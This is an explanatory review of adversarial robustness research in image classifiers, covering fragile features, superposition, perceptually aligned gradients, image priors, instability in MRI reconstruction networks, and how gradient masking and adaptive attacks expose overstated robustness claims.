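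### Reducing a fragile feature's weight without removing it

In a different model, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust training reduces the weight of a fragile feature but does not set it to zero. The two classes are Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ. They share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the examples vary around their centre in each direction. The classifier chooses the μ and Σ that make the training data most probable, and labels an example x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

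Suppose feature A has mean 1 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the features are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 10. An attacker moving an example from one class centre to the other must change A by 2 but B by only 0.2. A change of 0.2 uses the same ℓ2 budget in either feature, even though it is two standard deviations of B and only a fifth of one for A. Ilyas and colleagues traced all the vulnerability in this model to that mismatch. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attack raises the loss least when the variance is the same in every direction.

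Robust training leaves the learned class centres unchanged but replaces the covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. The formula blends the true covariance with I, which has the greatest relative effect on directions with little variance. With 1/λ = 0.02, the learned variance of A rises from 1 to 1.04, while that of B rises from 0.01 to 0.04. As a result, the weight on A falls only slightly, to 0.96, while the weight on B falls by three quarters, to 2.5.

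This also turns the gradient towards the line between the class centres. The gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is the list of weights, which was (1, 10) and is now (0.96, 2.5). The line runs in the direction (1, 0.1), so the angle between it and the gradient falls from about 79° to 63°.

Ilyas and colleagues proved the formula for small budgets and a slightly relaxed attack, in which the limit on the size of the perturbation holds on average rather than for every example. This difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows. Their result on gradients concerns only the worst case. Robust training reduces the largest angle that any choice of class centres can produce (from 79° to 68° for the variances above), but with many features the angle need not shrink for every pair of centres. The line between two centres is the difference between two average pictures, so a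 gradient that follows it need not look like an object. The theorem therefore does not fully explain the pictures of aligned gradients in the next section.

Even after robust training, the fragile feature B has a larger weight than the other feature. This fits the objection in the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial training may only reduce the weight of certain features.

### When a network stores more features than it has room for

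Both models assume that the classifier can read each feature separately, but features inside a real network may overlap. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. A common hypothesis is that the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of possible lists, and that a stronger feature moves the list further along its direction. A layer with 20 dimensions can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another.

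Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature changes the reading of another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

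where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the product vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose a "cat ears" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary picture might activate two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading, and the network can learn to ignore such small values. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.2 adds 1.0, as if cat ears were fully present. None of the 50 features has to be a faint pattern that predicts "cat". They only have to overlap with the feature for cat ears.

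Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and confirm that it had not changed. They forced the network to pass the evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the classes' representations had to overlap. Attacks fooled the network and closely matched the best perturbations calculated from these overlaps. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30.

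The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network was linear. The best perturbation of a linear network follows directly from its weights, so a gradient attack should find it with or without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative: attacks made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the two arranged their features differently, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were alike. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also have other causes. They present their explanation as an addition to the one based on fragile patterns in the data.

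### Does robust training reduce the overlap?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used a toy network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. One can measure its superposition exactly, as the number of features it represents per dimension.

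Gorton and Lewis first varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the input features were active. When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other, and the network packs more of them into the same space. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis expected this to hide part of the effect rather than exaggerate it.

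Gorton and Lewis then trained the toy networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. The resulting robust networks represented fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In one pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the total.

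In real networks, the researchers could test whether adversarial training affects superposition, but not whether superposition affects robustness, because they had no way to change the amount of superposition directly. They compared a standard ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with others trained against perturbations with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. The more features a layer packs together, the harder its values should be to rebuild. The autoencoders rebuilt the values of the more robust networks more accurately at each number of active features tested. Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones, two to four times as many after the third block of layers.

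Robust networks' lower reconstruction error is consistent with less superposition but does not establish it. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause, but robust networks may discard detail, which would leave layer values that vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found a less uniform effect. It also used sparse autoencoders, but it measured superposition by counting the features in use. The effective number of features is F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and pᵢ is each feature's share of the total activity. Four equally active features give F = 4, while four features of which one accounts for nearly all the activity give a value close to 1. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard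 or the network small, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity. The pattern held for several network designs and for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. If the measure is sound, a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, so lower superposition cannot explain robustness in general.

### Which features does the robust network drop?

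Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which reduces superposition because fewer features remain to be stored. He used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped when its vector had almost zero length.

He chose in advance which features would be fragile by multiplying 30 randomly selected features by 6.0 (robust) and the other 70 by 0.2 (non-robust). He then trained networks at four levels of sparsity, the probability that a feature is inactive. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

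The exact match comes largely from how he built the data. A robust feature is 30 times as large as a non-robust one, and the network's loss is the squared reconstruction error, so losing a robust feature adds about 900 times as much to the loss. The attack budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average length of the input. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any non-robust feature, which never exceeds 0.2, but cannot hide a robust one, which is typically above 4 when active. The network drops features far smaller than the attack, which is almost the same result as the threshold in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

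The network also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, so its non-robust features are not useful for predicting a label in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi, an independent researcher, acknowledges that his definition is an approximation and that the theory needs testing on real networks. He chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features than the standard one.

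His other experiment complicates the proposed explanation. All 100 features had the same size and distribution, so none was more fragile than another in the data, but the adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the standard one. It may have done so because storing fewer features leaves less interference for an attack to exploit. So when a robust network has fewer features, the missing ones weren't necessarily fragile or misleading.

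### Learning different features or storing them differently

If networks are vulnerable because they rely on fragile patterns in the data, a network that resists attack has probably stopped relying on many of them. If they are vulnerable because overlapping features interfere with each other, a robust network might use the same features as a standard one but store them with less overlap. Suppose a standard network recognises cows partly by grass, and the direction that represents grass overlaps with many others. Adversarial training could make the network harder to fool by separating these directions, without stopping it from using grass to recognise cows.

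Interference alone has trouble explaining the relabelling result from the previous section, in which new networks trained on perturbed pictures with seemingly wrong labels learned to classify ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, and that separately trained networks may share the same overlaps because networks tend to store together features that rarely occur together. Stevinson and colleagues' transfer result makes shared overlaps plausible, but neither paper's main experiments repeat the relabelling test while controlling superposition. Fragile patterns in the data remain the more direct explanation of the relabelling result.

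Both causes may operate in the same network, and robust accuracy does not separate them. Changing the overlap in a real network without changing its features would help distinguish them, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

### Robust against which changes?

Even when fragile features are the only problem, adversarial training penalises only those that the allowed perturbations can change enough to hurt the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as imposing a prior, meaning a preference about features that people choose before training. The perturbation budget and norm set that preference, so changing either can change which features survive.

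Suppose the ℓ∞ budget in Tsipras and colleagues' task is 0.02 instead of 0.06. The attacker can then no longer reverse the weak features, because each still contributes w(0.03 − 0.02) = 0.01w to the margin after the attack. Adversarial training therefore keeps some weight on them, although the features themselves haven't changed.

Changing the norm can even make the weak features, taken together, robust and the strong feature fragile. A perturbation that moves 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each has an ℓ2 length of 6. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 can move each of them by only 0.011, which leaves their average at 0.019y and its accuracy at about 97%. If the attacker changes only the strong feature, the same budget moves it from 1 to −0.1 and reverses its sign in every example.

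The calculation also works when the strong feature is not part of the object. Suppose x₁ records whether the picture contains grass, and the presence of grass matches the label "cow" or "not cow" 95% of the time in the training collection. Adversarial training with the original ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 produces a classifier that uses only the grass. In a new collection where grass matches the label half the time and the weak features are unchanged, that classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. The averaging classifier, which an attacker can defeat almost every time, still labels 99.87% of the unaltered examples correctly.

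## What do clean gradients and clean generated images show about a model?

Researchers cannot tell from robust accuracy which features a network has kept, so they also study four kinds of image made from the network: input gradients, large perturbations, images recovered from the network's internal values, and images generated by raising a class score. To make each one, they keep the network's weights fixed and calculate how its output or internal values depend on the pixels.

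### Gradients and large perturbations

An input gradient has one rate of change for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. The only processing Tsipras and colleagues did before displaying the rates was to clip extreme ones at three standard deviations from the mean and rescale them all to run from 0 to 1. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object, including in ten randomly chosen pictures from each dataset.

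To make a large perturbation, researchers run the same step-by-step search as in adversarial training, but with a much larger budget. The search can raise the loss for the correct label, as Tsipras and colleagues did, or lower it for a chosen target label. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained one robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and generated the images with a budget of 40. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 1 changes each pixel value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale, and a budget of 40 changes it by about 26. The robust networks' images took on visible features of another class, and many could pass for members of it. The standard networks' images looked like the original photograph with noise added.

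*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) altered images toward chosen classes, using 500 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 300. That budget is more than twice the typical distance between two photographs given in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, so it is large enough to replace the original object altogether. The resulting images did resemble the chosen classes.

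These comparisons show a difference between standard and robust networks, since the same procedure produced both sets of pictures. But a gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes around one photograph, and a network can rely on a feature that such changes don't affect. Suppose a network chooses between "cow" and "horse" using a grass detector that outputs 1 when at least a tenth of the picture is green and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that is half grass, no tiny change affects the detector's output, so the detector adds nothing to the gradient. The gradient may show only the outline of the cow, although replacing the grass with sand would change the answer. Following the gradient for many steps would not reveal the detector either, unless the other changes happened to remove most of the green.

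### Recovering a picture from a network's internal values

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training pictures by matching the numbers in a network's last layer before the output, known as a picture's representation. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the same kind of search to see what a representation contains. They took a target photograph x₂ and an unrelated starting picture x₁, and searched for a change δ that would make the two representations match:

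min over δ of ‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

Here R(x) is the representation of picture x, and the double bars denote ℓ2 distance. The optimization followed the gradient of this distance for 10,000 steps, with a limit on δ too loose to affect the result.

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, a standard one and a robust one trained against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard network correctly labelled 98.01% of unaltered pictures and 4.74% of attacked ones, while the robust network correctly labelled 92.39% and 81.91%. For each network, they altered a starting picture to make its representation match that of a target picture. The standard network's results often still looked like the starting picture even though the representations nearly matched, whereas the robust network's results looked like the target, whether the starting picture was another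 photograph or random noise. The robust network's results also looked like the target when it was an artificial pattern or belonged to a class absent from the training set.

Another version of the experiment depends less on how the pictures look. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the starting picture could change and measured how close its representation could get to the target's. In the standard network, a small change in the pixels brought the two representations close together, but in the robust network they stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the one used in its training.

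This helps with the earlier doubt that a network's features might change under attack but cancel each other out. Failing to reach one particular target does not exclude changes in other directions. But in their replies in *Distill*, Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's values in any direction:

R(f) = E[ max over x′ of ‖ f(x′) − f(x₁) ‖₂ ] / E[ ‖ f(x₁) − f(x₂) ‖₂ ]

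In this formula, f(x) is the list of values in the layer, x′ is any picture close to x₁, and x₂ is a different, randomly chosen picture. A value of 0.1 would mean the small perturbation with the largest effect changes the layer's values a tenth as much as switching to another picture does. By this measure, the layers of a robust ResNet-50 were stable, so large changes that cancel out seem unlikely in that network, at least for the perturbations tested.

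A recovered picture shows what information a representation contains, but the weights in the output layer determine how the classifier uses that information. If the recovered picture shows a cow standing on grass, the representation contains information about both, but the classifier could still rely mainly on the grass to predict "cow". The method also works for classes outside the training set, which suggests that a representation can contain features the network never had to use to choose a label.

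Engstrom and colleagues examined the numbers in a representation one at a time, starting from a photograph or noise and changing the pixels to make the chosen number as large as possible. With the robust network, the same number tended to bring out the same visible feature from every starting picture, such as stripes or red limbs. The test photographs that gave that number its highest values also contained the feature, so it was not just a product of the search. With the standard network, most of the resulting pictures looked meaningless. This is better evidence about individual features than a recovered picture is, but neither shows how much each feature contributes to a decision.

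### Generating pictures by raising a class score

Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to generate new pictures. To draw a member of class y, they chose a starting picture x₀ and looked nearby for the picture x with the lowest loss for that class:

x = argmin over x′ with ‖ x′ − x₀ ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, y)

Each starting picture was drawn at random to match the training images of its class in their average and in how their pixel values vary together. For ImageNet, this was done at a quarter of the full width and height, and the result was enlarged. The picture was then changed by following the classifier's gradient for 60 steps, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the start. The starting picture therefore has a blurred layout of the class's typical colours before the classifier has any influence, and some of the finished picture's realism may come from that layout.

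Santurkar and colleagues rated the pictures with two automatic measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate, standard classifier gives confident answers that vary across the collection. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the internal values that such a network computes for generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But their Fréchet distance was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, and that this raises the Inception Score by making the separate classifier more confident. If so, the high score is partly a sign of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the method did worse than BigGAN even on the Inception Score,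 with 7.5 compared with 9.22.

The same classifier could also fill in missing regions, turn sketches into photographs and enlarge small pictures. Its enlargements looked sharper than those from ordinary interpolation but scored only slightly higher on the usual pixel measure, at 21.53 decibels compared with 21.30. Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected examples, which guards against picking only the best ones. They described the link between gradients and visible features as unique to robust classifiers, but they did not test a standard classifier on the same tasks. The evidence comparing the two kinds of classifier comes from the work on gradients and representations.

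A classifier can also generate convincing pictures without being accurate. The network that generated the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of photographs correctly. To generate a dog, a network needs to give high scores to dog-like pictures near the starting point, but to classify the test photographs correctly, it has to score the right class highest among a thousand for each one.

Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget to tell horses from zebras, then tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. This failed because the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Blue sky, like the grass behind the cows, survives small perturbations, so a robustly trained classifier can still rely on it as a shortcut. A classifier trained on the same pictures with an ℓ2 budget worked better. Santurkar and colleagues thought the task was too simple, because the background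 was enough to separate the classes, and recommended richer training data.

The same group stated the general point in *Robustness Beyond Security*, a post on its blog Gradient Science. The post defines stability to mean that, for some constant C, the network's outputs for any two pictures within ε of each other differ by at most C · ε. It calls this condition "necessary, but not sufficient". Every feature people use satisfies it, but so do some features we don't want a model to use, such as the sky in the horse pictures.

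Generated pictures can therefore help people find a shortcut, if the shortcut is visible and the procedure brings it out. The post describes a similar way to investigate individual mistakes. The researchers found the number in the representation that contributed most to a wrong answer, then changed the photograph to increase it. In one case an insect turned into a dog's eye, which suggests why the network had answered "dog". They added that even if an answer is sensitive to small changes in a number, that number did not necessarily cause the answer.

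### Why do robust networks have aligned gradients?

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found aligned gradients under randomised smoothing, which classifies a picture by the most common answer over many noisy copies and comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Following the gradients of smoothed classifiers produced pictures that resembled the target class. This supports a link between aligned gradients and robustness in general, rather than the view that they are a side effect of adversarial training.

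However, part of the improvement could come from averaging. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies of the image. If each of 100 gradients contained the same faint outline plus independent noise, averaging them would keep the outline and reduce the noise tenfold. The smoothed classifier could therefore have an aligned gradient even if the network inside it does not.

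Tsipras and colleagues mention that Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had also produced networks with gradients closer to what people see, by penalizing the size of the input gradient during training. A satisfactory explanation of such gradients has to cover all these methods.

Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixel values, and researchers often picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, inside the larger space of grids. Some small changes, such as making a cat's ears slightly rounder, move a photograph along the surface to another natural-looking one. Most changes, such as adding random speckles, move it off the surface. In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed that gradients look aligned when a model is more robust to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

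Suppose that, near one photograph, a standard network's score rises by at most 2 per unit of movement along the surface of natural images, and by at most 20 per unit perpendicular to it. The gradient combines the two, so it lies about 84° away from the surface and looks like noise. If training reduces the 20 to 1 and leaves the 2 unchanged, the angle falls to about 27°, and the gradient looks much more like the difference between two natural pictures. It looks cleaner because the network responds less to speckles, while its response to the shape of the ears is no stronger than before.

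Srinivas and colleagues proved that a classifier robust to changes off the surface has gradients that lie close to it, and that the best possible classifier for the data would have this robustness. They then measured this robustness in networks trained with gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training. To avoid relying on human impressions, they scored alignment by how similar a classifier's gradients were to those of a generative model, which learns what natural pictures look like. Robustness and alignment were correlated. They also found that a network trained to resist perturbations that are too large stops responding to changes along the surface as well, and both its accuracy and its alignment fall.

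This explanation accounts for clean gradients without assuming that the network uses the right features. Replacing grass with sand, or a blue sky with a grey one, turns one natural photograph into another, so these changes move along the surface. A network that recognises cows by grass can be very robust to changes off the surface and have an aligned gradient that includes the grass.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether the reverse holds in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a network when its input gradient for a class points in the same direction as a target. Some targets were simple, such as the direction from the training picture to an example of the class or to the class average, and others came from a diffusion model. Networks trained this way, without attacked pictures, were significantly more robust than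 standard ones across several datasets and network designs. Robustness increased with better alignment, and the term also improved adversarial training.

Alignment and robustness therefore support each other in practice, though neither guarantees the other. The direction of a gradient doesn't measure how far a picture is from the point where the answer changes. Suppose the average pictures of two classes are only 0.5 apart in ℓ2 distance, and a linear classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. Its gradient can point exactly from one average to the other, yet a perturbation of just over 0.25 will move either average picture across the boundary. Clean gradients are also weaker evidence for any network trained as in this experiment, because the training loss rewards them.

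### Clean pictures from networks without robust training

A network that is easy to fool can still have stable early layers, and these may be enough to produce attractive pictures. In style transfer, a computer repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another by matching values inside a network. The method fails with standard ResNets, but Reiichiro Nakano reported in *Distill* that it works with a robust one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it also works with standard VGG and AlexNet, two older network designs. They found that the first few layers of both are almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet-50. Style transfer with either network worked when it used these early layers and failed when it used only the later, fragile ones.

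The predictions of these older networks are not robust. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues measured 73.36% accuracy for a standard VGG16 on unaltered images and 0.35% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Good style transfer is therefore evidence about the layers the method uses, but a classifier's answers may depend on fragile patterns that arise in later layers.

The clearest counterexamples use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brings the lists of matching pairs close together. To draw "a lighthouse at sunset", one can change the pixels until the picture's list is as close as possible to the list for those words. Doing this directly produces a noisy pattern whose list is very close to the list for the words but which shows nothing recognizable, as one would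 expect from a model not trained against perturbations.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures from the same model by describing the picture differently. They wrote it as a sum of many layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, all enlarged to full size:

x = enlarge(P₁) + enlarge(P₂) + … + P₂₂₄

The subscript gives the width of each layer in pixels. P₁ sets one colour for the whole picture, P₂ sets four broad patches, and P₂₂₄ can change every pixel separately. The computer adjusts all the layers at once to improve the match with the text. Fort and Whitaker also shifted the picture at random and added noise during the search, so that a pattern had to keep its effect when moved slightly. They did not change CLIP's weights or train another network. The method generated pictures from text and transferred styles, and its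 pictures had a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of natural photographs. The next section examines a defence against attacks that also uses the multi-resolution idea.

The sum can represent the same pictures as the pixels alone, because P₂₂₄ already covers every pixel, but searching with the sum reaches different pictures first. For example, suppose the gradient of the matching score for a row of four pixels is (4, −2, 4, −2). This is a uniform brightening of 1 plus an alternating pattern of strength 3. If the computer changes the pixels directly, a step of size 1 adds mostly the alternating pattern.

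If we add one coarse number that shifts all four pixels together, its gradient is the sum of the four pixel gradients, 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. One step then changes the pixels by (4, −2, 4, −2) plus 4 each, or (8, 2, 8, 2). The uniform part of the change has grown from 1 to 5, while the alternating part is still 3. Broad shapes now dominate the picture, even though the model and its pixel gradient are the same as before. With numbers at many resolutions, this advantage applies to patches of every size.

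*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, gets a similar result with a different method. It represents the picture as a small network that takes a position and returns the colour there, instead of storing pixels. The method adjusts this network's weights until CLIP scores the picture as a match for the text, while CLIP's own weights again stay unchanged. Different layers of the small network handle different frequencies, so the picture develops from coarse to fine. The method also starts from an initial state chosen to resist adversarial patterns, corrects for the systematic gap between the lists of numbers CLIP produces for pictures and for text, and adds a loss term that keeps the result close to the statistics of natural images.

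### What comes from the model and what from the image prior

An image prior is a preference for certain kinds of picture that comes from the procedure rather than the model under study. The multi-resolution sum and the loss term that keeps pictures close to natural statistics are both priors. Engstrom and colleagues warned in 2019 that priors make it hard to separate the model's effects from the prior's, and *Robustness Beyond Security* adds that a prior can hide signals the model uses. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used no priors when they recovered pictures from their robust network. In their comparison, adding random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from a standard VGG16, but they were still much less recognisable than those from the robust network.

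*Direct Ascent Synthesis* uses the same prior for every piece of text, so if the words "lighthouse" and "bowl of fruit" lead to different, recognisable objects, that difference has to come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker are therefore right to conclude that an ordinary model contains far more information about what things look like than you would guess from its noisy gradients. But the pictures are smooth and free of visible noise largely because of the procedure, since the same model produces noise when the computer changes the pixels directly.

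A clean picture made with a prior shows that visible features raise a model's score, but not that they are the only things that do, or even the most powerful ones. In the four-pixel example, the model responds three times as strongly to the alternating pattern as to the uniform brightening, although the finished picture suggests the reverse. CLIP also responds to faint patterns, though someone who saw only its clean pictures might conclude that it ignores them.

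Clean pictures made without a prior are more informative, because the model's own gradient has to favour visible changes over faint ones. They are good evidence that robust training has reduced a network's response to fragile patterns. They can't show that the response is zero, because a search along the gradient displays the patterns that raise the score fastest, which can hide weaker ones. They also can't show whether the network is responding to the object or its background, as the horses and the blue sky show.

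The procedure can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues studied pairs of pictures with the same representation, like those in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Earlier studies had reached conflicting results about whether such pairs look alike to people, and Nanda and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the loss used in the search. They could make any model appear to share very little with human perception by adding a term that favors pairs that look different. So even when a search on a robust network finds a similar-looking picture, quite different pictures with the same representation may still exist.

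### Networks that produce images

A clean picture is even weaker evidence when training directly rewards producing one, as in the image-to-image network meant to undo attacks. Networks that reconstruct medical scans are a well-studied example. To shorten an MRI scan, a hospital can collect only part of the usual measurements and have a network fill in the rest. The network learns to produce clean pictures whether or not the measurements contain enough information to determine the image.

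Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested several such networks in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*. Tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations could cause severe errors in the reconstruction. Some networks also blurred or lost small details that the researchers added to a scan, such as a mark the size of a small tumour. A network sometimes did worse when it received more measurements than it was trained on.

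Genzel, Macdonald and März reached a more favourable conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2020). They searched for the measurement errors that would damage a reconstruction most, and compared networks with total-variation minimisation, an older, provably stable method that favours images with few abrupt changes. Networks trained without special defences withstood these attacks well, including on real MRI data. Instability is therefore not inevitable, and each system needs its own test.

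Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Troublesome Kernel* when a network that reconstructs scans must be either unstable or inaccurate. Suppose two scans differ only by a small lesion, and the distance between the pictures is 1 but the distance between their measurements is only 0.01. A network that reconstructs both correctly must turn a change of 0.01 in its input into a change of 1 in its output, so an equally small measurement error can add or remove a lesion. A network that ignores such errors will give nearly the same picture for both patients, and at least one will be wrong, even if it looks clean.

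## Can a model seem robust and give clean images without being robust?

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes almost any model look robust. In at least two cases, researchers reported that an image classifier had high robust accuracy and gave clean images, but a stronger attack by other researchers eliminated most of the apparent robustness. The earlier attacks had missed the harmful perturbations.

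### When the gradient gives an attacker nothing to follow

Most attacks follow the input gradient, so they fail when the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before the picture reaches the network. Raising a value from 122 to 122.1 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of the other pixels, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Yet raising the value from 122 to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130, so the network receives a change of 10 when the attacker made a change of only 4. The rounding hides harmful perturbations without removing them, and an attacker can still find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

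This is an example of gradient masking, which can also arise by accident. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 pushes p towards 1 without changing any of its answers, so it can make a gradient-based attack fail without making the network more robust.

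*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network that seemed more robust than it was. The network correctly labelled 79.67% of the test pictures under an attack using the usual loss, but only 41.16% when the attack used a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's scores.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common masking was. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, none of which came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the perturbation budgets that the designers had set. They met three kinds of useless gradient, each with its own remedy:

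- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient.
- Others change the picture or the network at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
- Others pass the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of different variables to avoid the chain.

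One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had measured about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of roughly 8/255, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Adversarial training was one of the two methods in which Athalye and colleagues found no masking.

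They also listed five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that cannot see inside the model does better than one that can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Each sign suggests that the search is failing, because an attacker with more information or freedom should do at least as well as one with less. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on masking, because the signs don't cover every case.

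A defender has a harder task than an attacker, because the defender has to show that no attack within the allowed limits can succeed, while a single successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

### Standard attacks and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, after that defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences included some attempt at one. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

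One of the thirteen defences blends each picture with other, randomly chosen pictures and averages the network's answers. Its designers tested it by averaging several perturbations generated with a weak attack, and the network still labelled about 57% of the pictures correctly. Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated the gradient through the blending step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the network achieved without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

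Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to at least catch the common mistakes without any tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are gradient searches that choose their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly labelled only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. For 48 of 49 published models that involve no randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

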